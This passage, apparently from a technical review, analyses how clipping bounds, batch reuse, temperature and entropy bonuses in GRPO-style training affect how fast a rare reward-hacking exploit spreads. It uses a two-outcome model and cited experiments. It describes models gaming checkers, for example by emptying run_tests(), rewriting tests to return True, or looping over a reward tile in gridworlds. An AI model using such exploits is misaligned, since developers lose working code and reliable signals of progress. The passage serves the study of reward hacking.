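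When the reward is random and there is no clip, the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel out on average. Once earlier updates have lifted a token above the upper bound, the clip discards the upward pushes from lucky rollouts and keeps the downward pushes from unlucky ones, so the token's probability tends to fall. The tokens that reach the bound are mostly unlikely ones, and pushing them down makes the model's choices less varied. The lower clip has the opposite effect, because it discards the downward pushes on tokens that have already fallen and keeps the upward ones.

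With both bounds at 0.2, the upper clip had the larger effect and entropy fell. The mathematical result holds only if the clipped tokens are less likely than average in a specific sense. Park and colleagues say counterexamples exist, but the condition held throughout the runs where they checked it.

Entropy fell faster with real rewards, because rewarding correct answers also narrows the model's choices. Turning off the upper clip alone raised entropy under random rewards but not under real ones. In one setup with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy stayed steady when the researchers turned off the upper clip and tightened the lower one to 0.15. Tighter settings sometimes made entropy grow out of control.

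The higher-entropy models were about as accurate on single answers but more likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts. This second measure is the chance that a group of eight contains a passing answer, and if the checker has a gap, that answer can be a hack. Settings that preserve rare correct answers should therefore also make the model more likely to find a rare exploit.

The upper clip may also suppress an exploit before it works. A model might try to redefine the test function several times before it succeeds. Until then, the opening token of the attempt appears in both failed and passing rollouts, so some updates raise its probability and others lower it. If the token's probability ratio has risen past the bound, the clip discards only the upward updates. A higher bound would reduce this bias and make the model more likely to keep attempting the exploit. This is an inference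 from the random-reward results, and no experiment has tested it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also trained models on coin-flip rewards, and entropy again fell with clipping and rose without it. They tested the claim that clipping explains why random rewards sometimes improve a model's math scores, and concluded that it does not, because accuracy often improved without the clip and could decline with it. Removing the clip can also make training unstable. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

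One team reports that the clip usually affects under 1% of tokens in GRPO training, and that it never affected more than 0.2% in its runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team calculated that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the change that clipping made to it. The upper bound can still matter for an exploit despite these low averages. At a rate of 0.1%, the clip affects about four tokens in a 4,096-token answer. Those tokens are mostly unlikely ones, and a single unlikely token can decide whether the answer is a hack.

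Their theory includes a choice between two options, which has the same form as the two-outcome model. Without a clip, random rewards raise the entropy of that choice on average when the rarer option has a probability below about 17.6%, so the rarer option tends to become more likely through noise alone. The effect is small because it depends on the square of the step size.

### Why the same bound gives different results

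Raising the upper clip bound, known as clip-higher, does not reliably prevent entropy collapse. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and two versions with an entropy bonus also failed. The fourth version used a higher upper clip bound, and entropy fell more slowly but still collapsed. Verma argues that a higher bound lets the probabilities of good rare tokens grow but does not remove the pressure that concentrates the model's choices.

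The fifth version kept the upper bound at 0.28 and added a rule that drops the update for tokens with both high probability and high advantage. Entropy declined slowly and had not collapsed by step 750. Verma gives no figures for the run with clip-higher alone, and his account concerns one agent. His warning is still useful, because the problem can seem solved if a test run ends before a delayed collapse.

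In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while DAPO's clipping bounds preserved considerably more. In some experiments, though, entropy under DAPO rose uncontrollably.

Part of the difference came from rounding. Common training software stores the logarithms of token probabilities in the 16-bit bfloat16 format before it calculates the ratio. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this biases the measured ratio upwards, so tokens hit the upper bound too early and the lower one too late. This is like setting the lower bound wider than the upper one, the reverse of DAPO's choice. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld with more precise numbers, DAPO's entropy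 rose rapidly instead of collapsing.

Rounding error in log probabilities is largest when tokens are rare, as they are when an exploit starts. For probabilities between about 0.03% and 1.8%, bfloat16 can represent logarithms only in steps of about 0.03, at least eight times coarser than for tokens above 50%. With an upper bound of 0.28, a rare token whose true ratio is 1.24 can therefore be computed as 1.28, so clipping stops reinforcing it early. Two teams that both report this bound may let a rare exploit grow by different amounts.

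Petrenko and colleagues also proved that if token ratios stay inside the clipping bounds, entropy after an update stays between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times its old value. Clipping does not guarantee that the ratios stay inside those bounds.

ADAPO is a version of DAPO that adjusts the upper clipping bound during training to control rises in entropy. It fixes the lower bound at 0.2 and starts the upper bound at 0.28. At each iteration, it compares the model's entropy with the entropy at the start of training. If entropy has fallen, it multiplies the upper bound by 1.05, up to a maximum of 0.32. If entropy has risen, it multiplies the upper bound by 0.95, down to a minimum of 0.2. ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than plain DAPO.

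ADAPO would probably do little to stop an exploit, because it adjusts the bound using only average entropy, which a rare exploit barely changes. The bound would therefore not tighten while the exploit was still small. Once the exploit had spread and made the rollouts alike, entropy would fall and the rule would raise the bound towards 0.32. By then the exploit's token could be too likely for any of these bounds to restrain, since a token with a probability above about 76% cannot reach a ratio of 1.32. The higher bound would instead let behaviours that were still rare grow faster, which could include an honest solution or another exploit.

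## What happens when one batch is used for several updates?

When a trainer updates a model several times on the same batch, a rare exploit becomes common in fewer batches, because each extra update rewards the same rollouts again. The clip limits how many of those updates have an effect. In the two-outcome model, using four updates per batch instead of one cuts the number of batches needed by half to three quarters, depending on the clip. Researchers who study reward hacking do not seem to have varied this setting while counting exploits, so the experimental evidence comes from work on training collapse and from one study of a reward that the model could raise by becoming more confident.

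### Why trainers reuse rollouts

A model writes an answer one token at a time, whereas an update processes the whole answer at once. *When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that generating rollouts often takes over 80% of the GPU hours in this kind of training. Using each batch for several updates is therefore an obvious way to save money.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes mini-batch updates as common practice, and these can use each rollout just once. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives four as a typical number of updates between samplings. It calls this number the "rollout staleness", because later updates train on answers from an increasingly outdated model. Repeated passes over the same rollouts are less common. Miao and colleagues report that production systems have mostly gone back to using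 each rollout once, because reuse tends to make training collapse.

The difference matters for a rare exploit. If only one rollout in the batch contains it, splitting the batch rewards it once, while four passes over the whole batch reward it four times. The difference shrinks when a batch is large enough to contain several rollouts with the exploit, as DAPO's would be.

### What changes at the second update

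By the second update, the exploit's token is more likely than it was when the model wrote the rollout. The loss weights the token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, so a 10% rise in probability increases that weight by 10%. Once the ratio passes the upper bound, clipping removes the gradient.

Reusing a batch therefore strengthens the push on a rare token for a while and then stops it. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) analyses these two effects by measuring how widely the ratios spread among tokens with similar starting probabilities. As updates accumulate, the spread grows, the amount of clipping changes, and the largest contribution to the gradient can shift from rare tokens to common ones or the reverse. A finding that rare tokens dominate training with one update per batch may therefore not hold with eight.

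Reusing a batch also gives lucky results too much weight. Suppose a model's method of tampering with the tests works one time in ten. If one attempt succeeds, four updates on that batch reward it four times before the model can try again. If each update used a fresh batch, later attempts would mostly fail, and training would push the behaviour back down.

An unlucky failure also counts four times, so reuse adds noise more than bias. If the noise in one update has a standard deviation of σ, the total noise from four updates has a standard deviation of 2σ with independent batches and about 4σ with the same batch. As a result, runs with identical settings will differ more in when an exploit begins to spread rapidly. An exploit that always works, such as replacing `run_tests()` with an empty function, has no lucky or unlucky outcomes for fresh samples to correct.

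### A worked example with reuse and a clip

Suppose that each update adds 0.1 to the exploit's log-odds, unless the clip blocks it. Growing from 0.1% to 5% of answers means raising the log-odds from about −6.9 to −2.9, which takes 40 updates. With one update per batch, that is 40 batches. (This and the section's other calculations about exploits are arithmetic, not measurements.)

If the trainer makes four updates on each batch with an upper bound of 0.2, the first update brings the token's ratio to about 1.11 and the second to about 1.22. Because 1.22 is past the limit of 1.2, the third and fourth updates add nothing. The log-odds rise by 0.2 per batch, and the exploit reaches 5% after 20 batches.

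With DAPO's bound of 0.28, a ratio of 1.22 is still below the limit of 1.28, so the third update also raises the ratio, to about 1.35. The exploit then needs 14 batches. Without a clip, all four updates raise the ratio and the exploit needs 10.

| Updates per batch | ε_high = 0.2 | ε_high = 0.28 | ε_high = 0.4 | No clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
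| 8 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 3 |

In this example, starting from a bound of 0.2 and two updates per batch, neither raising the bound to 0.28 nor going to four updates has any effect alone. Making both changes cuts the time from 20 batches to 14. An experiment that varied one setting at a time could miss this interaction. The step size also matters, because with steps of 0.05 all four updates fit under a bound of 0.2 and the clip has no effect.

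With four updates per batch and a bound of 0.2, the exploit takes half as many rollouts to spread as with one update per batch, but twice as many gradient steps (80 instead of 40). A plot of the hack rate against gradient steps would therefore make it look as if reusing batches slows the spread of hacking.

The example assumes that every update includes a copy of the exploit, so it understates how long the exploit takes to spread. A batch of 128 rollouts has a 12% chance of containing an exploit with a rate of 0.1%. If the exploit grows only in batches that contain a copy, the averages with batches of this size rise from 40, 20, 14 and 10 batches to about 105, 55, 38 and 29. Reuse still reduces the number of batches by nearly the same proportion, because an exploit that grows faster also appears more often.

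The example also gives every update the same strength. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) derives that GRPO's average push towards a rare correct option shrinks with the square root of the option's probability. By that rule, the push at 0.1% is about a seventh of the push at 5%, so real growth would be slower at the start. Finally, the example leaves out the ratio's effect on the gradient. Including it changes the three figures for four updates from 20, 14 and 10 to 19, 12 and 9.

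*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* examines whether trainers could drop the ratio from the objective, since it uses memory and computation and most recipes make few updates per batch. Clipping depends on the ratio, so dropping the ratio would also remove the clip. The exploit would then spread as in the no-clip column unless something else limited how far the model moved.

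### Replaying the rollouts with the largest advantages

Some trainers keep rollouts for later batches. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores individual rollouts in a buffer, discards those that are too old, and adds some of the rest to each fresh batch. It gives priority to rollouts with large positive or negative advantages. On five mathematics benchmarks, with three sizes of Qwen3 base model, the method did better than plain GRPO and simpler forms of replay.

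This selection rule would favour a newly discovered exploit, because a rollout gets the largest advantage when it passes and the rest of its group fails. The buffer can then supply the exploit to later batches that contain no new copy, shortening the wait in the 128-rollout calculation. An honest solution that was the only one in its group to pass would get the same help. Yoo and colleagues tested the buffer on mathematics, not reward hacking, so this is an inference from how the buffer works.

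### Why reuse can make training collapse

Miao and colleagues attribute the instability to the ratio being a factor in the gradient. A language model gives tiny probabilities to most of its vocabulary, so a small absolute change in one of them produces a large ratio. The large ratio strengthens the next update, which raises the ratio further.

The two-outcome model shows how quickly this can compound without a clip. If the first update adds 0.1 to the exploit's log-odds and each later update grows with the ratio, the eighth update is nearly three times as large as the first and the tenth more than five times. Twelve updates on one batch would raise the exploit from 0.1% of answers to about a fifth. Real optimisers limit the size of each step, so the growth would be slower.

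The clip breaks this loop for a token in a rewarded rollout, so the danger that Miao and colleagues describe comes from failed rollouts, where the upper bound does not apply. At a ratio of 5, training pushes down the probability of a token in a failed rollout five times as hard as at the first update. A few such tokens can dominate the update and damage the model.

A token in a failed rollout can have a high ratio because it also appears in successful ones. Reusing the batch could therefore add to the clip's bias against exploits that work only sometimes, since each failed attempt pushes the exploit's opening token down harder as its ratio grows. This would not protect against an exploit that always passes.

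Miao and colleagues trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and agent tasks such as simulated shopping and answering questions with a search tool. Models trained with repeated passes over each batch improved faster at first, but their performance then fell sharply, often before reaching the final level of models that used each rollout once.

The collapse coincided with a sudden change in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token, while the other layers stayed stable. The size of the output layer's gradient gave a clear warning, but the share of clipped tokens, the size of the whole gradient and the KL divergence from the model that wrote the rollouts did not. The researchers proved that a large output-layer gradient implies that the model has moved far from the one that wrote the rollouts.

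Their remedy, Dynamic Gradient Gating, checks for that signal before each repeated update. The trainer measures how much the squared size of the output layer's gradient has changed since the previous update and compares this change with the last 20. If the increase is unusually large, the trainer discards the gradient before it reaches the optimiser, stops reusing the batch and samples a new one. In the experiments, the trainer used each batch for at most four updates. Models trained this way matched the single-use baseline with between about a third and a half of the rollouts. The time savings were smaller, with speedups of 1.3 to 2.1 times.

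The gate would probably not catch an exploit. It reacts to a surge in the gradient, while a successful exploit can become more likely by a steady amount in each batch and gets no direct gradient once it passes the clip bound. By preventing collapse, the gate also lets developers reuse rollouts for longer, so an exploit could need fewer rollouts to spread. Miao and colleagues measured only performance, so their results do not show how the gate affects exploits.

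A KL penalty may also help keep training stable when batches are reused. Kaddour trained small transformers to reverse a sequence of tokens, making several passes over each batch and giving a reward only when the whole answer was correct. On seven-token sequences, GRPO got 14.5% of answers wrong at the end of training with a KL penalty, compared with 66.6% without one. These models are tiny and had to learn the task from scratch, so the gap may be much smaller for a pretrained language model.

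### Where training ends up

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that clipping and reusing a batch do not change the policies at which training can settle, if steps are small and the update is averaged over all possible batches. The paper is mainly about rewards that depend on the whole group, such as bonuses for varied answers, but the proof covers any advantages.

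At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. If the average update is zero at that point, the model does not change, so later updates on the batch are zero too. If the average update is not zero, each small step raises the objective, so the model must be different at the end of the batch. The policies that training leaves unchanged, called fixed points, are therefore the same for any clip bound and any number of updates.

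Simulations with four possible answers and upper and lower clipping bounds of 0.2 tested this result. With the average update computed exactly, the clip acted on at least 54% of samples early in training, yet every run reached the same fixed point as training without a clip. Sampling 256 rollouts per batch added noise. With one update per batch, the policy ended within 0.008 of the fixed point, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the answers' probabilities. The largest gap was 0.025 with four updates and 0.074 with eight, because the later updates fit the noise in the batch. The most common answers ended with a slightly larger share than at the fixed point.

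For a choice between two outcomes, those gaps are about 1.3 and 3.7 percentage points. Shifts of that size would hardly matter to a developer whose model already uses an exploit in most of its answers.

This result is compatible with the collapses that Miao and colleagues saw. Training can stop at a fixed point, but the proof does not guarantee that a real run gets there. Those collapses came from finite batches and from tokens so rare that their ratios could grow enormously. A simulated policy with four answers has few chances to produce such a ratio.

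The result is also consistent with the large differences in speed in the worked example. On a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, the exploit rate in the two-outcome model without a KL penalty has only two fixed points, 0% and 100%. Once the model has sampled a working exploit, training moves the rate towards 100%, and the number of updates per batch affects how soon it gets there.

When a problem has an honest solution and there is no KL penalty, any mixture of honest solutions and exploits is a fixed point as long as every answer passes, so the final mixture depends on the path training takes. In the two-outcome model with small steps, extra updates that speed up the growth of both kinds of answer equally don't change the final mixture, but a clip that blocks only the faster-growing kind can. With a KL penalty in the reward, each prompt has a single optimum, so reusing a batch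 should mainly affect how fast training approaches it.

### A reward that the model could inflate

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* comes closest to testing how reuse affects hacking. It replaced the checker with measures of the model's own confidence. One of these, self-certainty, is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. A model can raise it without solving anything, by becoming more confident and writing shorter answers. The model does not have to find this strategy by luck, as it would a rare exploit, because some rollouts are always a little more confident than others. The experiment therefore shows how fast a model exploits a flaw it can reach from the start.

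The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems outside the training data. With one pass over each batch and no KL penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.2% around step 50 and fell to 9.3% by step 200. With three passes, accuracy peaked at 14.8% at step 20 and fell to 9.2% by step 103.

If each step is one round of sampling, as is usual in the library they used, three passes reached the same low point as one pass with about half as many rollouts but more updates. Each pass had two mini-batches, so the three-pass run made about 620 updates over 103 steps, while the single-pass run made 400 over 200 steps. This comparison is rough because the single-pass run may have reached its low point before step 200.

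Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 seems to have delayed the collapse somewhat, but it did not prevent it. At step 80, accuracy was still 13.0% and answers were about 1,460 tokens long. The paper compares this with the unpenalised run at step 200, when answers had shrunk to about 600 tokens. Step 90 is a fairer comparison, and by then the unpenalised model's answers had already fallen from more than 7,000 tokens to below 1,000. The researchers varied the penalty and the number of passes separately, so they did not test whether the penalty would still help with three passes.

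Extra passes had mixed effects on the other confidence measures. When the reward was low entropy at each token, three passes led to a final accuracy of 8.3%, compared with 13.9% for one pass, and each answer filled almost the whole length limit. When the reward was the gap between the two most likely tokens, final accuracy was slightly higher with three passes (14.2%) than with one (13.3%), but the three-pass run stopped at step 79 and the single-pass run at step 150.

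Extra passes helped most when the reward came from running the code against tests. With three passes and a clip value of 10, accuracy reached 17.7% at step 103, compared with 15.4% for the usual single pass. The loose clip may explain part of that gain. The paper does not separate its effect from that of the extra passes. The researchers had also added test cases to the training problems so that fewer wrong programs would pass, which reduced the reward available from exploits. They measured accuracy on separate problems and did not count exploits during training.

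## Does an entropy bonus help exploits start or stop them taking over?

An entropy bonus makes a rare exploit more likely and a dominant one less likely, but at the weights developers use, neither effect is strong enough to decide whether the exploit takes over. Raising the weight further would ruin the model's writing before it restrained an exploit. Only one published experiment appears to have varied the bonus while measuring hacking. In that experiment, a weight of 0.01 changed nothing and a weight of 0.1 broke training.

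### The bonus in the two-outcome model

The entropy of the decisive token is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and its slope is ln((1 − q)/q). A bonus with weight α adds α times this slope to the reward of 1 that the exploit earns, so the push on the exploit's log-odds becomes

$$\Delta z=k\,q(1-q)\Big[1+\alpha\ln\frac{1-q}{q}\Big]$$

At α = 0.01 and q = 0.1%, the extra term is about 0.07, so the exploit grows 7% faster. At q = 50% the logarithm is zero and the bonus has no effect. Above 50% the term is negative and the bonus slows the exploit's growth, though by only 2% at q = 90%.

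The exploit stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, at log-odds of 1/α. With α = 0.01, that means odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 in the exploit's favour. The table lists the odds calculated the same way for other weights.

| α | Extra push when the exploit is at 0.1% | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Final share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.6% shorter | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 5.5% shorter | nearly 100% |
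| 0.1 | 69% | 37% shorter | 99.995% |
| 0.5 | 345% | 74% shorter | 88% |

The bonus weights that leave a noticeable share of other answers at the end also speed up the start the most. GRPO shrinks every figure in the middle columns because dividing by the group's standard deviation strengthens the reward term but not the bonus. In groups of sixteen, the extra 7% falls to less than 2%.

Unlike the reward, the bonus pushes up the probability of the exploit's token even in a batch where no rollout contains it, because the trainer calculates entropy from all of the model's next-token probabilities. But the push is still multiplied by q, so if a token's probability is tiny, it hardly changes. An exploit with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 7,800 batches of 128. With k = 4, roughly the value that fits Prime Intellect's "midnight" run, a bonus of 0.01 would raise that probability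 by less than half a percent over those 7,800 batches.

A real model could respond more strongly than this, because its parameters are shared across tokens. The bonus rewards entropy at every token, and the easiest way to increase it may be to flatten all the model's token distributions at once. That would make rare tokens more likely everywhere, including those in the exploit.

### Why a strong bonus produces gibberish first

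Entropy equals the logarithm of the number of options minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing KL divergence from uniform. At the optimum, answers that earn the same reward are equally likely, whether or not they make sense. If the reference is a language model instead, a failed but coherent answer stays far more likely than a string of random tokens.

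A real model samples each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, nearly all of them wrong at any given position. The entropy bonus treats equally unlikely tokens the same, whether they start an exploit, start a new proof or are fragments of unrelated words. Spreading probability looks harmless in the two-outcome model because the only alternative to the exploit there is an ordinary answer.

Longer answers make this worse. GRPO applies both the full advantage and the entropy bonus at every token, so a 1,000-token answer effectively sets 1,000 entropy bonuses against a single reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a uniformly random token has an entropy of about 11.5. At α = 0.001, 1,000 random tokens would therefore receive a total bonus of 11.5, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Taken literally, the objective scores gibberish above a correct answer at any α above about 0.0001.

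Training usually doesn't get there because the entropy bonus pushes on an unlikely token in proportion to its probability, and a confident model gives nonsense tokens almost no probability. The push grows as those probabilities rise, though. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a stray one, 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one. Once nearly every rollout fails, the rollouts in a group all get the same reward, so the reward no longer pulls the model back. Researchers call this runaway process "entropy explosion".

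Experiments suggest that entropy bonuses can destabilize training at coefficients close to those developers might try. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 caused an entropy explosion in Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 40, while 0.001 did not. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. With a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and answers became much longer.

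Below that level, the same experiment found that the bonus helped on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that the role of entropy bonuses in training language models remains unclear, because developers have achieved strong results both with and without them. It also notes that entropy is concentrated in a few planning and transition tokens, so applying the same bonus to every token is inefficient.

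### Finding exploits and keeping alternatives alive

Greater variety in the rollouts makes the model more likely to sample an exploit in the first place, and it also keeps the model sampling other answers after the exploit has started to spread. An experiment could easily confuse these two effects.

The evidence for the effect on discovery is indirect. Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 in their LeetCode runs and found that hacking appeared earlier with more rollouts. More rollouts raise the chance that a group contains an exploit, as more varied output would, but they do not change the model's entropy. At a starting exploit rate of 0.09%, that chance is 1.4% for a group of 16 and 5.6% for a group of 64. Deng and colleagues did not vary the entropy bonus or the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random as it increases.

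Temperature should affect a rare exploit more than any usual value of α does. In the two-outcome model, an exploit with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 appears in about 0.3% of samples at 1.2 and in only 0.001% at 0.6, a hundredfold drop from temperature 1. This matters because most of an exploit's waiting time comes from its rarity. The effect is larger for an exploit that depends on several unlikely tokens, because the change applies to each of them.

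Developers have tried temperatures in this range, but they measured accuracy rather than exploits. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models in stages, compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in coding tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse coding results, and high ones can cause entropy explosion, according to the report. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that a higher temperature postpones entropy collapse without preventing it. Lowering the temperature to keep exploits out of the samples would probably cost the model some coding skill too.

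*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* varied the temperature between 0.8 and 1.2 in runs that rewarded the model for low token-level entropy in its own outputs, the reverse of an entropy bonus. Training collapsed in different directions depending on the number of rollouts per prompt. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking that takes different forms depending on the strength of the training signal. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

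The other effect, preserving alternatives to the exploit, depends on what those alternatives are. If the model has already learned an honest method, more spread gives that method a chance to be sampled alongside the exploit. But random variation should generally damage long honest solutions more than short exploits. Suppose again that each token has a 0.1% chance of being a stray one, and that any stray token in a critical position ruins the attempt. An exploit that needs ten exact tokens survives 99% of the time, while an honest solution that needs 500 survives about 61% of the time. Real programs tolerate some variation, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

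### Entropy collapse

Without an entropy bonus or some other safeguard, a model's outputs tend to become less varied during training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that pure reward maximisation ends in a degenerate distribution, with the model's probability concentrated on the highest-reward output.

How fast this happens depends on which tokens earn the reward. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give an approximate formula for the change in entropy at one position:

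$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log p_a,\;p_aA_a)$$

Here η is the step size, p_a is the probability of token a and A_a is its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that earn positive advantages are already likely, because the covariance is then positive, and rises when those tokens are unlikely. Petrenko and colleagues derive a similar result and point out that a model well matched to its task will therefore lose entropy even when the trainer uses each rollout only once.

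A spreading exploit therefore raises entropy at first. In the two-outcome model, the entropy of the decisive token rises from 0.008 when the exploit is at 0.1% to a peak of 0.69 at 50%, then falls back towards zero. Average entropy barely changes, since even the peak adds only 0.0007 to the average of a 1,000-token answer.

Collapse matters for training because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If 99% of a model's answers to a prompt pass, or 99% fail, only about 15% of groups of sixteen answers contain both passes and failures. At 99.9%, only about 1.6% of groups do.

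The effect of collapse on hacking depends on which solution the model has settled on. If it settles on an honest solution before it has sampled the exploit, the collapse protects it from hacking. If it settles on the exploit, an honest solution earns the same reward, so even a group that contains one gives no reward signal in its favour. The exploit's share of answers then changes only through the entropy bonus and, if the recipe has one, the KL penalty. The entropy bonus is weak. At α = 0.01, with the exploit at 99% of answers, its push is about 1/550 of the reward's largest push.

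After a developer repairs the checker, the model can unlearn the exploit only if some rollouts try something else and pass. If all sixteen rollouts in a group use the exploit, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero. Preserving entropy could help here, even though it does little to prevent the takeover itself.

Khalifa and colleagues found signs of a collapse onto an exploit in their puzzle experiment. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on examples containing hacks, hacked in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely token, but in 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1. It always used the same hack, rewriting the test to return `True`. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target instead, and its hack rate hardly depended on temperature. These results show that random sampling can produce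 other answers even when one hack dominates, but because only finished models were tested at different temperatures, they don't show how the temperature during training would have affected the hack.

Collapse can also remove rare correct answers. Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts at a test problem was correct. After GRPO training, the models did worse than before on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons, although their single-attempt accuracy had generally improved. Rare exploits that the model has not yet sampled would probably disappear in the same way.

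Low entropy alone is a poor guide to how training is going. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models solved 61% and 71% of a 500-problem mathematics test. Another, Clip-Cov, is designed to prevent entropy collapse. Its 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on the same test at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. By then it was writing until it hit the length limit and almost never marked a final answer. Nearly every group of attempts contained only failures, so most updates got no information from the reward.

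Petrenko and colleagues, however, found that models that kept more entropy over the whole of training scored higher on the test. The results may differ because the tasks and methods differed, or because Petrenko and colleagues added up entropy across the run while *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared final checkpoints.

### The gridworld experiment

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, directly tested whether an entropy bonus gets a model to stop using an exploit. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. The model moves a character up, down, left or right on the grid. The prompt shows the grid and the available moves but does not explain the goal or the rewards.

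They trained four Qwen2.5 Instruct models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. In two of them, the reward used for training differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted:

- In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a penalised tile, but the training reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward counts it either way.
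- In Boat Race, arrow tiles pay out when the character crosses them in the right direction. The designers wanted laps of the track, but stepping back and forth over one arrow also pays.

The other two test robustness and have a single reward. In Island Navigation the character must reach a goal without entering water, and in Distributional Shift the layout changes between training and testing.

Every run used GRPO with groups of four and a KL weight of 0.01. All four models scored near the bottom on every puzzle before training and had learned the exploits by the end. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a training reward of about 22 by moving back and forth over an arrow, but their hidden reward ended near 0, out of a maximum of about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the two smaller models ended with a hidden reward near 0 and a much higher training reward. Two of the three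 7-billion-parameter runs reached a training reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached a training reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The gap is about 15 points at both sizes, so the larger model got better at reaching the goal but apparently kept taking the shortcut.

Çağatan and Zhao then added an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same strategies as without it, except in Distributional Shift, where they were already doing well. With 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated at large negative values. Çağatan and Zhao describe the range between a useless coefficient and a destabilising one as narrow.

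The end of that range where the bonus does not help fits the two-outcome model, in which a bonus of 0.01 barely changes the speed and does not change the outcome. The width of the range is less certain, because the two coefficients the paper reports are ten times apart. The paper does not include the curves for these runs. The KL penalty was also on throughout, so the experiment does not show what the bonus would do alone.

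The paper's explanation is that the bonus encourages variety in single tokens, while escaping the exploit requires the model to commit to a different route for many moves. If a lap takes eight correct moves in a row and the model makes each with a probability of 10%, it completes a lap about once in 100 million attempts. Doubling that probability at every move still gives only about one lap in 400,000 attempts.

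One prompt asked the model to consider unexplored parts of the grid and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but settled on the same strategy as before once it found the shortcut. The prompt therefore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, as the two-outcome model predicts for a change that only makes the exploit rarer at the start. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two did not help, and neither did a training method that gave credit to individual moves.

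These results are more informative about whether an entropy bonus can dislodge an exploit than about whether it helps a model find one. The models found the gridworld exploits almost immediately, whereas overwriting a test function starts out rare. In groups of four, an unusual strategy also has few chances to appear beside the common one. A bonus might do more with larger groups and a model that has already learned an honest solution that can compete with the exploit.

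### Bonuses that adjust themselves

A fixed entropy coefficient can be too weak for one model and too strong for another, so some researchers let the trainer adjust it. Zhang and colleagues propose Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which measures the model's entropy at the first step and sets a lower target, by default 40% of the initial value. The trainer raises a global coefficient by a fixed amount when entropy falls below the target and lowers it when entropy rises above the target, but never below zero.

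AER also gives harder problems a larger bonus. For each prompt, it calculates the share g of rollouts that passed and multiplies the global coefficient by (ρ − g)/ρ, or by zero if g is above ρ. The default for ρ is 0.2. With sixteen rollouts per prompt, a prompt gets the full bonus if they all fail, about 69% of it if one passes, and none if four pass.

Accuracy improved on four mathematics tests, with the score averaged across them:

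| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base, one attempt | Qwen3-8B-Base, one attempt | Qwen3-8B-Base, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 45.3% | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
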